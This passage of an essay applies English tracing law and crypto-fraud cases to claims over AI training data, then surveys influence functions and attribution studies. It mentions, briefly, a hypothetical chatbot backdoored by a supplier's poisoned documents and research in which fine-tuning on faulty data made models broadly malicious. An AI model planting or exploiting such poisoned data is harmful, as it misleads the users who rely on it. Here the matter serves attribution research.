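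Tracing can also miss a real effect. Nair takes an example from Dale Oesterle, an American law professor who argued in 1983 that tracing should depend on causation. A thief has $100 in gold coins and needs $100 worth of food. He steals bonds worth $100, exchanges them for food and eats it. He still has the coins only because of the theft, but the victim cannot trace into them, because the thief never exchanged the bonds for the coins. Oesterle thought this irrational. English judges have nevertheless insisted on a link between particular assets. In 2008 the Court of Appeal refused to give a company a charge over the home of a man who had received its misappropriated money, because he had bought the house in 1998, before he received the money in 2006.

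Tracing is therefore of little use to the company with the backdoored chatbot. If a supplier provided 2% of the training documents, a rule like the one in *Foskett* might attribute 2% of the model to that supplier, whether those documents caused all of the fault or none of it.

### Value, transactions or causes

If tracing does not depend on effect, lawyers need another way to explain what connects the old asset to the new one. Lord Millett adopted an explanation popularised by Smith, in which tracing follows value, and value passes from stolen money into whatever the thief buys with it. In 2015 the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, used this idea to allow tracing even when a wrongdoer buys something on credit and later repays the debt with trust money.

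Whayman (2018), in *Obligation and Property in Tracing Claims*, reports an objection by Tatiana Cutts. If a trustee takes £10 and buys a bottle of wine worth £100, the beneficiary can trace into the wine. The value has changed tenfold, so it cannot be what connects the two. Cutts concludes that the connection is the transaction in which the trustee exchanged the £10 for the wine.

Whayman agrees about transactions but thinks the rule that a fiduciary may not keep an unauthorised profit is needed to explain them. On his view, the beneficiary can claim the wine because the trustee owed her a duty when he bought it. This also explains *Hallett* and *Oatway*, where the judges traced the money according to who had done wrong. Nair also starts from the trustee's duty. A trustee who misuses his power over someone else's asset loses the right to say what the transaction meant, and the owner can adopt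 it if it turns out well. That fits both the lottery ticket and the gold coins, which the thief could keep or spend.

Cutts's objection is a serious problem for the novelist if she relies on the value account, which looks the most promising for her because people naturally say that the value of her books is now in the chatbot. Value can be traced only through a transaction, and the developer did not give up her books in exchange for weights. Oesterle's causal test is much closer to what attribution methods are meant to measure, but the House of Lords rejected a causal test in *Foskett*.

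### The right a contributor would start from

Lord Browne-Wilkinson began by identifying what the purchasers owned before Murphy did anything wrong. The trust deed made the £2.6 million theirs in equity, and their claim to the insurance money continued that right. A data contributor would need a similar existing right to start from.

The novelist's copyright in her books is property, but the developer did not take it or exchange it for anything. The developer copied the text, and the novelist still has both the text and the right to stop others from copying it. In a 1916 case, a husband had 18 of his wife's beaver skins and four of his own made into a coat for his mistress, and the court let the wife recover the coat. The wife no longer had her skins, because they had been made into the coat. A claimant who traces normally has to choose between the original asset and its substitute, but if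 the novelist recovered a share of the model on the same reasoning, she would have both the share and her books.

Contributors of much other training data are in a weaker position, because they may have no property right in it. English courts have generally been reluctant to treat information as property. Nair discusses *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), in which two judges suggested that a trustee could hold confidential information on trust, but others rejected that analysis. She also cites a 1999 case in which a court rejected an attempt to trace from information into its proceeds. A person whose forum posts went into a training set might have copyright in the wording, but not in the facts about her life that the model learned from the posts.

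Even a contributor who does own something faces a further difficulty. Lord Browne-Wilkinson distinguished the policy from a house because money can be divided in proportion to what each person put in, whereas nobody can separate a house into the land and the money spent on it. A model's weights seem closer to the house, like the altered buildings in *Re Diplock*. Smith also argues that insurance on an object, such as a building, may need different treatment from life insurance, because the payout depends on the loss of the object as well as on the premiums. A model's value similarly depends on the developer's engineering and computing power, so even a court willing to trace into the model would have to decide how much of its value to exclude before dividing the rest among contributors.

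The best reply starts from a duty instead of a property right. Suppose the novelist's agent secretly sells copies of her unpublished manuscripts to an AI developer for £50,000. The agent is a fiduciary and may not profit from the position without her consent. Nair notes that, since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, a fiduciary holds an unauthorised profit on trust, whether the link between the profit and the breach is transactional or causal. The novelist could therefore claim the £50,000 without proving that a manuscript is property or that it changed the model.

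Whayman's account offers a way to extend this to the developer. Courts have long treated people who receive trust property knowing of the breach as if they were trustees, and he argues that making them account for their profits is only a small step further. But the novelist would first have to establish that the developer received trust property, which raises the disagreement in *Boardman* again. She would then need to show which of the developer's profits came from her manuscripts, and that could well require the evidence of effect that the purchasers in *Foskett* did not need.

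A developer that collects text from public websites usually has no fiduciary relationship with the people who wrote it. Silver (2018), in *Tracing and Common Law Claims to Substitute Assets*, argues that tracing is never justified without one. Lord Millett and Lord Steyn said in *Foskett* that there was no good reason to keep separate tracing rules for common law and equity, which might have allowed claimants outside fiduciary relationships to trace. But that view was not necessary to their decision. In 2003 the High Court held that tracing into a mixed fund still required a fiduciary relationship after *Foskett*, according to a barristers' summary of the case, Maitland Chambers' *Peter Shalson & Jean-Claude Mimran & Ors v Onofrio Russo & Ors* (2003).

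A contributor with enough bargaining power could create the duty in advance by requiring the developer to hold a fixed percentage of its revenue on trust for her. Her share would then come from the agreement, and if the developer spent the money, she could try to trace it through the payment records in the ordinary way.

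## D'Aloia v Persons Unknown: a tracing method rejected at trial

A tracing claim can be hard to prove even when the payment records are complete. In the High Court case *Fabrizio D'Aloia v Persons Unknown Category A & Ors* (2024), every transfer was on a public ledger. The claimant still could not prove where his money had gone, because the judge could not rely on his expert's method.

In December 2021 D'Aloia, the founder of an online betting company, opened an account with td-finan, a website he believed was connected with a large American broker. It was a scam, and he lost about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency. Part of this was tether, a digital token that its issuer, Tether Ltd, aims to keep worth one US dollar. People hold tokens in wallets, which resemble numbered accounts. A shared ledger called a blockchain records transfers between wallets, but not who controls each wallet.

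On 10 January 2022 D'Aloia sent 999,987 tethers to a wallet the fraudsters controlled. His expert, a private investigator named Robert Moore, traced a chain of 14 transfers, starting with that one. The last transfer put 400,000 tethers into a wallet at Bitkub, a Thai exchange, for a customer named Ms Hlangpan. Moore said that 46,291 of them were D'Aloia's. She withdrew almost all of the proceeds within days, and D'Aloia sued Bitkub.

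### One wallet and several answers

In his report for the trial, Moore stated that he had used first in, first out. To support this method, he cited a magazine article about Cambridge researchers who proposed applying *Clayton's Case* to stolen bitcoin. But the entries for one wallet in the chain show that he had not traced the money this way.

| Time | Entry | Tethers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February, before 9:18 | Opening balance | about 781,000 |
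| 9:18 | In (Moore attributed 96,022 of these to D'Aloia) | 183,000 |
| 9:52 | Out | 18,731 |
| 10:00 | In | 5,433 |
| 10:04 | Out | 31,000 |
| 11:01 | In | 500,000 |
| 18 February, 4:58 | Out (the transfer Moore followed) | 400,000 |

Under first in, first out, none of the 400,000 tethers was D'Aloia's, because about 730,000 from the opening balance were still in the wallet when the 400,000 left. The rolling charge would make about 25,700 of those tethers his, if Moore's earlier figures were right. Moore's figure of 46,291 is exactly 96,022 minus the two smaller withdrawals. He seems to have taken both entirely out of D'Aloia's money, although the wallet held more than 900,000 tethers then. When Bitkub's barrister asked him to justify deducting the 18,731, he said he was trying to find out who the fraudsters were.

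D'Aloia's lawyers argued that Moore had used "customer FIFO" instead of the strict rule. Moore explained that he treated his client's money as the first in and the first out. Less than a week before the trial, the lawyers wrote in a letter that he ignored the opening balance, later deposits and withdrawals of 1,000 tethers or less, and then followed the largest withdrawal next in time. They defended this as practical, because a wallet may have thousands of transactions and they understood that no commercial software applied the strict rule.

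Moore had described the last step differently on other occasions. In 2022 he said he had chosen a transfer because it was the closest match to the amount his client had lost. In his trial report he said he followed the next withdrawal of the same size or more. The judge, Richard Farnhill, tried all three versions on the wallet that received D'Aloia's 999,987 tethers. None led to the withdrawal Moore had followed, 326,868 in February, which was neither the largest nor the closest match and was smaller than D'Aloia's payment. It was the sixth withdrawal after that payment, and the fraudsters had already taken out 510,000 in January. If Moore chose the wrong withdrawal, the transfers he traced after it were of somebody else's money.

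Moore's result also depended on who had hired him. Working for D'Aloia, he ignored the deposit of 500,000 in the table and traced the 400,000 back to the deposit of 183,000. If the owner of the 500,000 had hired him, he would have ignored the 183,000 as part of the opening balance and traced the same withdrawal to the 500,000. Farnhill pointed out that first in, first out is arbitrary, but equally so for everyone, whereas Moore's approach favoured his client over other victims.

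### Two programs that disagreed

Moore first worked mainly with a program called TRM Labs. Its licence did not allow him to use the results in court, so he used another program, Crystal Blockchain, for the trial. The amount he traced to Bitkub fell by more than half, and he said his earlier use of TRM Labs was a key reason.

Nobody explained to the court why the programs disagreed. Moore produced no documents describing how either program worked, and Farnhill could only infer that their methods differed. The results also depended on the user's choices. Crystal Blockchain let Moore follow either the next transfer in time or the outgoing transfer closest in size to the incoming one, and he accepted that a change in how he used the program had altered the amount claimed. English court rules require experts to describe the range of opinion on a question and give reasons for their own position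 within it. Moore said that his approach reflected how criminal gangs move money, but he had also acknowledged that their methods are unknown except in the rare cases where the police make arrests.

Bitkub's expert had not traced the money, so D'Aloia's lawyers argued that Moore's conclusions were the only ones before the court. But D'Aloia still had to prove his case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely true than not, and Farnhill did not accept that Moore's evidence reliably showed any of D'Aloia's tokens reaching Bitkub. He did accept that Hlangpan's account had received laundered money, but that was not enough because the wallets held money from many victims. The company with the backdoored chatbot could fail in the same way if several suppliers had planted poisoned documents.

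Courts can sometimes infer a connection without a full trace. In *Relfo v Varsani* (2014), a director sent £500,000 of his company's money to an account in Latvia. Later that day, another company paid an associate of his the same amount in dollars, less 1.3%. Nobody could show how one payment had funded the other, but the Court of Appeal treated them as equivalent to a direct payment. D'Aloia's request for the same treatment failed because his case involved many victims and several conversions into ordinary money. The novelist's invented slang is closer to *Relfo*, since it has no obvious rival source.

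### Other methods, and the issuer's records

Bitkub argued that a claimant has to use first in, first out, proportional sharing or the rolling charge. Farnhill disagreed. He held that, at least in a fraud case, a claimant may use another method if it treats all innocent claimants comparably and the claimant supports it with proper evidence. He relied on the Privy Council's 2015 decision about bribes paid to a mayor of São Paulo. Brazil wanted to trace the bribes into a series of payments, but some of the bribes had arrived after the last payment. The Privy Council held that the order of the entries should not matter if the steps belonged to one coordinated scheme.

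A method is therefore not barred just for being new. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use training data attribution in court, although, as *Foskett* shows, a measure of effect may not establish what a property claim requires.

Farnhill also considered whether D'Aloia could have followed his actual tokens instead of tracing substitutes for them. He could not have done so if, as one view holds, each transfer destroys a token and creates a new one. The other view is that the same token persists as it moves. Moore had said in passing that he could not pick out D'Aloia's tokens within a mixed balance but that Tether could, and a paper describing the tether system mentions tracking tokens in circulation. Farnhill concluded that a tether persists and keeps its identity in a mixture. In principle, D'Aloia could therefore have used Tether's records to follow his tokens without an allocation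 rule, but nobody had produced those records.

This is the less secure of the two holdings. Farnhill admitted that the evidence was thin and hard to reconcile with a 2023 case, in which another judge thought tracing tethers might be impossible after an exchange had moved them into its pooled wallet. Being able to track tokens in circulation also doesn't mean knowing which tokens in a balance came from which sender.

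The comparison with AI is only partial. A developer's records could settle an inclusion claim, but even a complete log would not identify one contributor's part of the weights, as the one-weight model showed.

### The buyer who did not know

A claimant who successfully traces his property can still lose to a good-faith purchaser. Someone who pays for property honestly, without notice of another person's equitable interest in it, takes it free of that interest. Murphy's children in *Foskett* could not use this defence because they had given nothing for the policy. An exchange may be able to use it, since it credits the customer's account in return for the tokens.

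Farnhill held that the defence applies to tether but that Bitkub had not proved it. Hlangpan had declared an income of less than 30,000 baht a month. Shortly before the 400,000 tethers arrived, she withdrew 9 million baht within three minutes, although her daily limit was 2 million. Bitkub's system should have blocked the account and alerted staff, and the tethers should have set off another alert. The next day she withdrew another 13 million baht, and Bitkub offered no evidence of why it had let her. If a transaction has features that point to wrongdoing unless explained, the recipient has to ask for an explanation before relying on the defence.

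This finding did not help D'Aloia, because he had not proved that Bitkub received any of his tokens. Even if he had, the money was gone, so he would have needed a personal claim against Bitkub for knowingly receiving trust property, and he had not brought one.

If a court gave the novelist an equitable share in a model's weights, a hospital that had already bought a copy from the developer without knowing of her claim could use this defence. She might still trace her share into the money the hospital paid. She could also still sue for copyright infringement, which does not depend on owning any part of the weights.

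### Later cases and the 2025 Act

Courts have continued to act on tracing evidence that nobody contests, and this can hurt people who are not in court. The law firm CMS's commentary *Jones v Persons Unknown* describes how a fraud victim won a 2022 judgment for 89.6 bitcoin against the exchange Huobi. His expert had traced the bitcoin to a wallet there, and Huobi had not responded to the claim. Huobi handed over the bitcoin and recouped it from that wallet. The expert was wrong, and the assets in the wallet belonged to the company Kyrrex and others. In 2025 a judge refused to set the judgment aside, partly because the judgment had not required Huobi to use Kyrrex's assets. The Court of Appeal heard Kyrrex's appeal on 24 June 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kyrrex Limited v Jones* (2026).

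In *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026), the High Court applied Farnhill's ruling on following to about 32.5 stolen bitcoin. The victim's investigators traced all of it to the same exchange, now called HTX, although the fraudsters had pooled it with other people's. They used last in, first out, which treats the newest deposit as the first to leave, and the judge was satisfied that the bitcoin had kept its identity. This reasoning is doubtful because last in, first out is another convention for allocating withdrawals and cannot show which coins moved. But the judge was deciding whether to continue a freezing order, for which the victim needed only a good arguable case, and neither defendant appeared. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* adds that the decision did not appear to address whether the bitcoin had gone into a pooled wallet at HTX.

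The court had better evidence of identity in *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026). RPC's *Cryptocurrency* reports that when the court froze the assets, it compared last in, first out with a method based on bitcoin's own transaction records. In the later judgment, according to Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain*, the court accepted that bitcoin does not merge into a single balance. Each transaction creates separate outputs that stay identifiable until somebody spends them. The court ordered the return of the victims' bitcoin, but awarded ordinary money for their Ether and USD Coin because those tokens lose their individual identity on transfer. This is hard to reconcile with Farnhill's view of tether, since USD Coin is also a dollar token. Here too, the defendants against whom the court gave judgment had offered no answer.

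Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession, such as a car, nor a thing in action, such as a debt. Farnhill had already reached that conclusion for tether. The Act contains no rules on tracing, mixtures or good-faith purchasers, and it does not give owners of digital assets every remedy that owners of goods have. Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion* reports that in *Yuen v Li* (2026) the High Court struck out a claim over more than 2,300 bitcoin for conversion, the tort of wrongfully dealing with someone's goods.

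The Act does little to help the novelist. Farnhill contrasted tokens, which only one person can hold at a time, with information such as a postcode, which many people can know at once.

### Preparing a method for trial

Farnhill did not set out a general test for forensic methods, but Moore's mistakes suggest that an attribution expert should choose one method and record the program, its version and its settings before seeing which contributor the result favours. Attribution methods often disagree, so an expert who chooses after seeing the results may find one that suits the client.

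The expert should then apply the same procedure to other contributors. If the resulting shares add up to more than the whole, the procedure fails as a way of proving share claims. Effect claims need a different check, because effects need not add up to the total, as with Murphy's premiums. For these claims, the expert should at least get the same figure for a contributor whichever side is paying.

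Attribution also requires the developer's records, including the list of training documents, the order of the batches and any saved copies of the weights. English courts can order even an outsider to a dispute to disclose information about misappropriated property. In *Wilden*, the judge required good grounds for thinking the property was the claimant's and a real prospect that the information would help find it. But HTX had already failed to comply with an earlier order and suggested that the victim contact the police.

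Moore could not check his results because nobody knew where D'Aloia's tokens had gone. An attribution researcher working with a small model can test a method by removing some of the training data, retraining, and seeing whether the method predicted the change in the model's behaviour.

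## Influence functions tested by retraining

The direct way to test a claim about the effect of a contributor's data is to retrain the model without that data. This is practical for one contributor and a small model, but ranking a million training examples this way would require training a million more models. An influence function estimates the result of each retraining from the existing model.

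### From a mean to a language model

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2.5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 is −1.5.

To estimate that effect without recomputing the mean, we can treat the mean as a small model with one parameter, θ, chosen to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each number x is (θ − x)²/2. The gradient of that loss is θ − x, so at θ = 4 the five gradients are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6. They sum to zero because θ is at the minimum. If the 10 counts for slightly less, the weighted gradients no longer sum to zero, and θ has to move until they do. How far it moves depends on the curvature, which is how fast the average gradient changes as θ changes. Here the curvature is 1, so θ starts to move at a rate of −6 per unit of weight taken from the 10. The 10 makes up one fifth of the average, so the estimated effect of removing it is −6 × 1/5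 = −1.2.

The estimate falls short by 0.3 because it uses θ's starting rate of change throughout. θ changes faster as the 10 loses weight, since the other numbers then make up more of the average. For a mean of n numbers, the true effect is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. The estimate is therefore 20% too small with five numbers, but the error is negligible with a million.

The same reasoning works for a model with many weights. Let θ now stand for all the weights, n for the number of training examples, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and ∇L for its gradient. Let θ* be the weights at which the average training loss is lowest. If z loses an amount ε of its weight in the average, the new minimum θ(ε) satisfies

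(1/n) × [∇L(z₁, θ(ε)) + … + ∇L(zₙ, θ(ε))] − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*), so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, with a row and a column for every weight. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is equivalent to dividing by the curvature. Setting ε to 1/n removes z altogether.

A claimant wants to know about a behaviour, so the last step is to choose a query q, such as a sentence in the novelist's invented slang, and work out how the loss on q changes:

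change in loss on q if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists of numbers on either side of it entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, the model would assign q a lower probability without z, so z supported the behaviour.

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores for any query also sum to zero. The scores therefore can't be percentages of the behaviour. Assigning each contributor a share requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages the value a contributor adds over all the orders in which contributors could join.

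### Replacing the Hessian

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to study how sensitive an estimate is to single observations. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse and colleagues scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

The main practical obstacle is the Hessian. For a model with 100 million weights, it has 10¹⁶ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Practical methods replace it with something smaller and often compress the gradients too, using random projections that roughly preserve the similarities between gradients.

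Gradient similarity takes the least compute. It ignores curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the direction of the query's gradient. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of the training examples and queries, and gives less weight to the directions that turn up most often.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is the closest to the original formula. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the signals entering a layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's curvature table then splits into two much smaller tables. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its full table would have about 348 billion entries. The two smaller tables have about 1.2 million entries in total.

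Many of these methods also rescale every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate the ranking. The score is then a similarity between −1 and 1, which can still rank examples but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

### Models trained with and without chosen sentences

Researchers applying influence functions to the training data of language models had mostly judged whether the top-ranked examples looked relevant. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen first established which sentences a model needed, then checked whether influence functions could find them.

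The researchers picked something a model might learn, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full data and another, from the same starting weights, only on the remaining sentences. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since those depended on the removed sentences. For each item, they scored a sample of about five million training sentences for influence and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

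The models used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, a model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. For facts, it had to rank the right answer above all other candidates in three differently worded versions of the same statement. The table gives results for the largest grammar model and for two models tested on facts.

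| What the model had to learn | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Top ten from the removed set, best influence method | Word matching, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% | worse |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about the same |
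| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% | worse |

The word-matching program, BM25, is a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It scored perfectly on "himself" because the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct and incorrect versions. Those versions differed only in the pronoun, so searching for it was enough. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

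The results for facts are the most relevant to a publisher of reference books. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by a net 3.7 points in one model and 3.2 in the other. The model trained on openly licensed text had learned about 113 of the 601 facts that appeared often enough in its corpus. Its filtered counterpart lost 52 of those but got about 30 others right, apparently because the filtering had also removed some competing answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The filtered model still knew more than half of the 113 facts, so a publisher who had supplied all the removed sentences could not have proved an effect on those answers.

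The top-ranked sentences for facts were also odd. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of them mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", so a payment scheme based on these scores would reward people for supplying them. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to the rescaling of gradients, which gives a name more weight in a very short text.

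Even where the figure in the table is low, the other top-ranked sentences may have been relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may well have helped, and most of the apparent misses for grammar were of this kind. The researchers did not retrain without those sentences, so the study does not show how much they mattered.

Ranking by the difference between two versions also requires a matching wrong sentence, which is rarely available for a real chatbot's output. Using the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings for three of the tasks but was not enough for "himself" or "anymore".

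The study used small models, one model design and one random seed, and its filters missed some relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that influence functions find relevant data on average. They also warn that the scores may identify the wrong data, which could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of harmless material.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more direct test is to remove the examples that an influence function ranks highest and train again. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues at Yale did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Their models had 67 million weights and were trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that displayed it directly, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the remaining sentences. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of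 similar length and word frequency.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing these sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by word matching. This is good evidence that influence functions can find data that matters even when it does not look relevant.

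However, the 60,000 sentences were about 2.5% of the training data, far more than most contributors supply to a large model. Dai and colleagues also caution that their result does not mean the scores predict the size of an effect, and a claim for damages would normally require an estimate of that size.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that removal also worked for bad behaviour. They further trained language models on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious well beyond medicine or programming. When the researchers removed the top-ranked examples and repeated the training, another AI system rated the new models as much less malicious. But they also found that ordinary influence scores tend to favour examples with similar wording over those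 with similar meaning.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got a much less encouraging result. They studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no answer. In each case they picked 2.5% of the examples used for further training, either those that should have encouraged declining or those that should have discouraged it. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, keeping the training order fixed. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. The results probably differ from Kowal's partly because half of Kowal's data pushed the model the same unusual way, whereas nobody had planted the behaviour that Luo's team studied.

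When Luo's team kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the answers, the models changed a lot, and more than when the team rewrote random examples. The team could therefore use the scores to find examples where new text could change the model, even though the original text had not had the predicted effect. In a dispute over poisoned data, an expert might show that altering the supplier's documents changes the chatbot. That would not prove that the documents the supplier delivered had affected it.

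### Why scores and retraining differ

The derivation above relied on the assumptions that training had reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights had that loss. Large neural networks meet neither condition. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues measured how much each departure from the theory contributes to the gap between influence scores and the results of retraining.

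Three differences accounted for most of the gap between the influence estimates and the retraining results. Retraining normally starts from fresh random weights and may end at a different minimum, whereas an influence function describes small movements around the existing weights. Developers also usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so some of the change after retraining may come from training for longer rather than from removing the example. The third difference comes from damping, which means adding a small positive number to the curvature. Researchers do this because the Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse, as the loss is flat or bends downwards in some directions, but damping also penalises large movements away from the current weights.

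Two other errors, from approximating a curve by a straight line and from approximating the inverse, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would change if someone pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they are now. They call this the proximal Bregman response function, and it differs from the effect of retraining the model without that example.

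That can be what a developer needs to find mislabelled examples. But a contributor with an effect claim is asking about a model that never saw her data, so the substitution matters a great deal to her. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to estimate it.

Retraining has its own problem because training is partly random. The starting weights and batch order depend on a random seed, so a developer who trains twice on the same data with different seeds gets two different models. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from influence functions and two other gradient methods were also inconsistent when the researchers reshuffled the training data.

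Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the outcome so little that the variation between runs hides the change. If the example shifts a measurement by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a researcher would need about 800 runs with it and 800 without it to get an average difference twice its standard error.

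An example can also matter without changing the average result. In one small experiment, removing a certain data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. If a supplier's documents made a chatbot leak records in one training run out of ten, it is not obvious whether they "caused" the leak in the model the company happened to get. An ordinary leave-one-out comparison, with one run on each side, would probably miss the effect.

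Influence functions also work less well for groups. The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores, but even for a simple mean, the effects of removing members separately don't sum to the effect of removing them together. In the set 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, removing the 4 alone leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 10 alone lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2. The arithmetic gives no way to assign the extra 0.5 to either number. Copies cause a bigger problem. If the training data contains two publishers' copies of the same novel, removing either copy alone could have almost no effect, so the two effects would sum to almost nothing even if removing both copies changed the model a lot.

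### Following the whole training run

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives an example the same score whether the model saw it on the first day of training or the last. Unrolling methods follow the effect of an example through the run. After each update,

effect now = (1 − step size × curvature) × effect before + new push

The new push is zero unless the example is in the current batch. With many weights, the curvature is again a table of second derivatives, this time for the current batch.

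The earlier one-weight model shows the difference. Its first update used A's example, whose right answer was 4, and B's, whose right answer was 0, and moved the weight from 0 to 1. Without A's example the weight would have stayed at 0, so the true effect of removing that example is −1, which unrolling gives exactly. The influence formula gives ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5, because it is calculated as if training had finished at a weight of 1.

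The curvature in this model is 1 and the step size is one half, so each update halves the remaining effect of an earlier one. If A's example appeared only in the first batch, ten more updates would reduce its effect to about a thousandth of its original size. In a real network, the effect of an early example does not always shrink, since later training can also amplify an early difference.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that unrolling tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but needs more computation and memory, because a straightforward version has to compute and store curvature information at every step. They describe a way to carry the effect forward without storing all of this information, but each calculation follows only one example or group. They also prove that, under certain conditions, unrolling and influence functions give nearly the same answer after enough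 training. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90%.

SOURCE (Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse, 2024) reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments and using typical gradients and curvature for each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the effect through the entire run, working backwards from the behaviour. It needs a training run that can be repeated exactly, and it has to repeat the backward calculation for every new query. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their study because neither scales well to large numbers of queries.

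A claimant with one disputed behaviour needs only a few queries, so MAGIC might be practical for her if the developer had kept the batch order and random seed. Its results would apply to the particular run that produced the chatbot. That seems closer to what a court would want to know than an average over hypothetical runs, though the developer could reply that a different shuffle of the same data might have given a different result.

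### When methods disagree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), Schoenegger and Roth at the University of Vienna compared 12 attribution methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity judgements from a separate text model, and counts of shared words. They gave seven base models further training on each of five datasets, producing 35 models, and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each model.

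Methods from different families generally produced very different rankings. The researchers also tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on similarity judgements from a separate text model. Influence functions and simpler gradient methods belong to the same family, and each could often predict how the other would order two documents, but their full rankings were almost unrelated.

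Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain without the top-ranked documents, so their results can't establish which methods were right. Other studies suggest that the best method depends on the task. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) tested how well several methods found 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 chats. On a scale where 1 is perfect, two gradient methods scored 0.66 and 0.63, word matching scored 0.29, and a third gradient method, DataInf, scored 0.15. The three gradient methods scored almost the same at tracing facts to the examples that stated them.

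Tracing literary style may call for different methods from tracing facts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on old books from Project Gutenberg. They used each attribution method to choose ten training passages for a text the model had generated. They then gave the model one more training step on those passages and measured how much the probability of the text changed.

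For Wikipedia, passages chosen by word matching changed it by 57%, and those chosen with a general text-similarity model changed it by 30%. For the books, word matching changed it by 103% and text similarity by 216%. TrackStar's passages did no better than random ones on Wikipedia and only slightly better on the books, though the researchers used TrackStar without its adjustment for queries. Their own method beat all of these at ten passages. One more training step on a passage doesn't show the effect of never having trained on it, so they also retrained the book model without the top-ranked passages for four generated texts. The loss rose most when they removed the passages their own method had picked.

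A novelist who claims that a chatbot copies her style would therefore benefit from hiring an expert who uses text similarity, while the developer might prefer one who counts shared words. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. D'Aloia's expert had the same freedom when he decided which withdrawals to follow. An honest expert could also mislead a court by using one familiar method and never trying the others.

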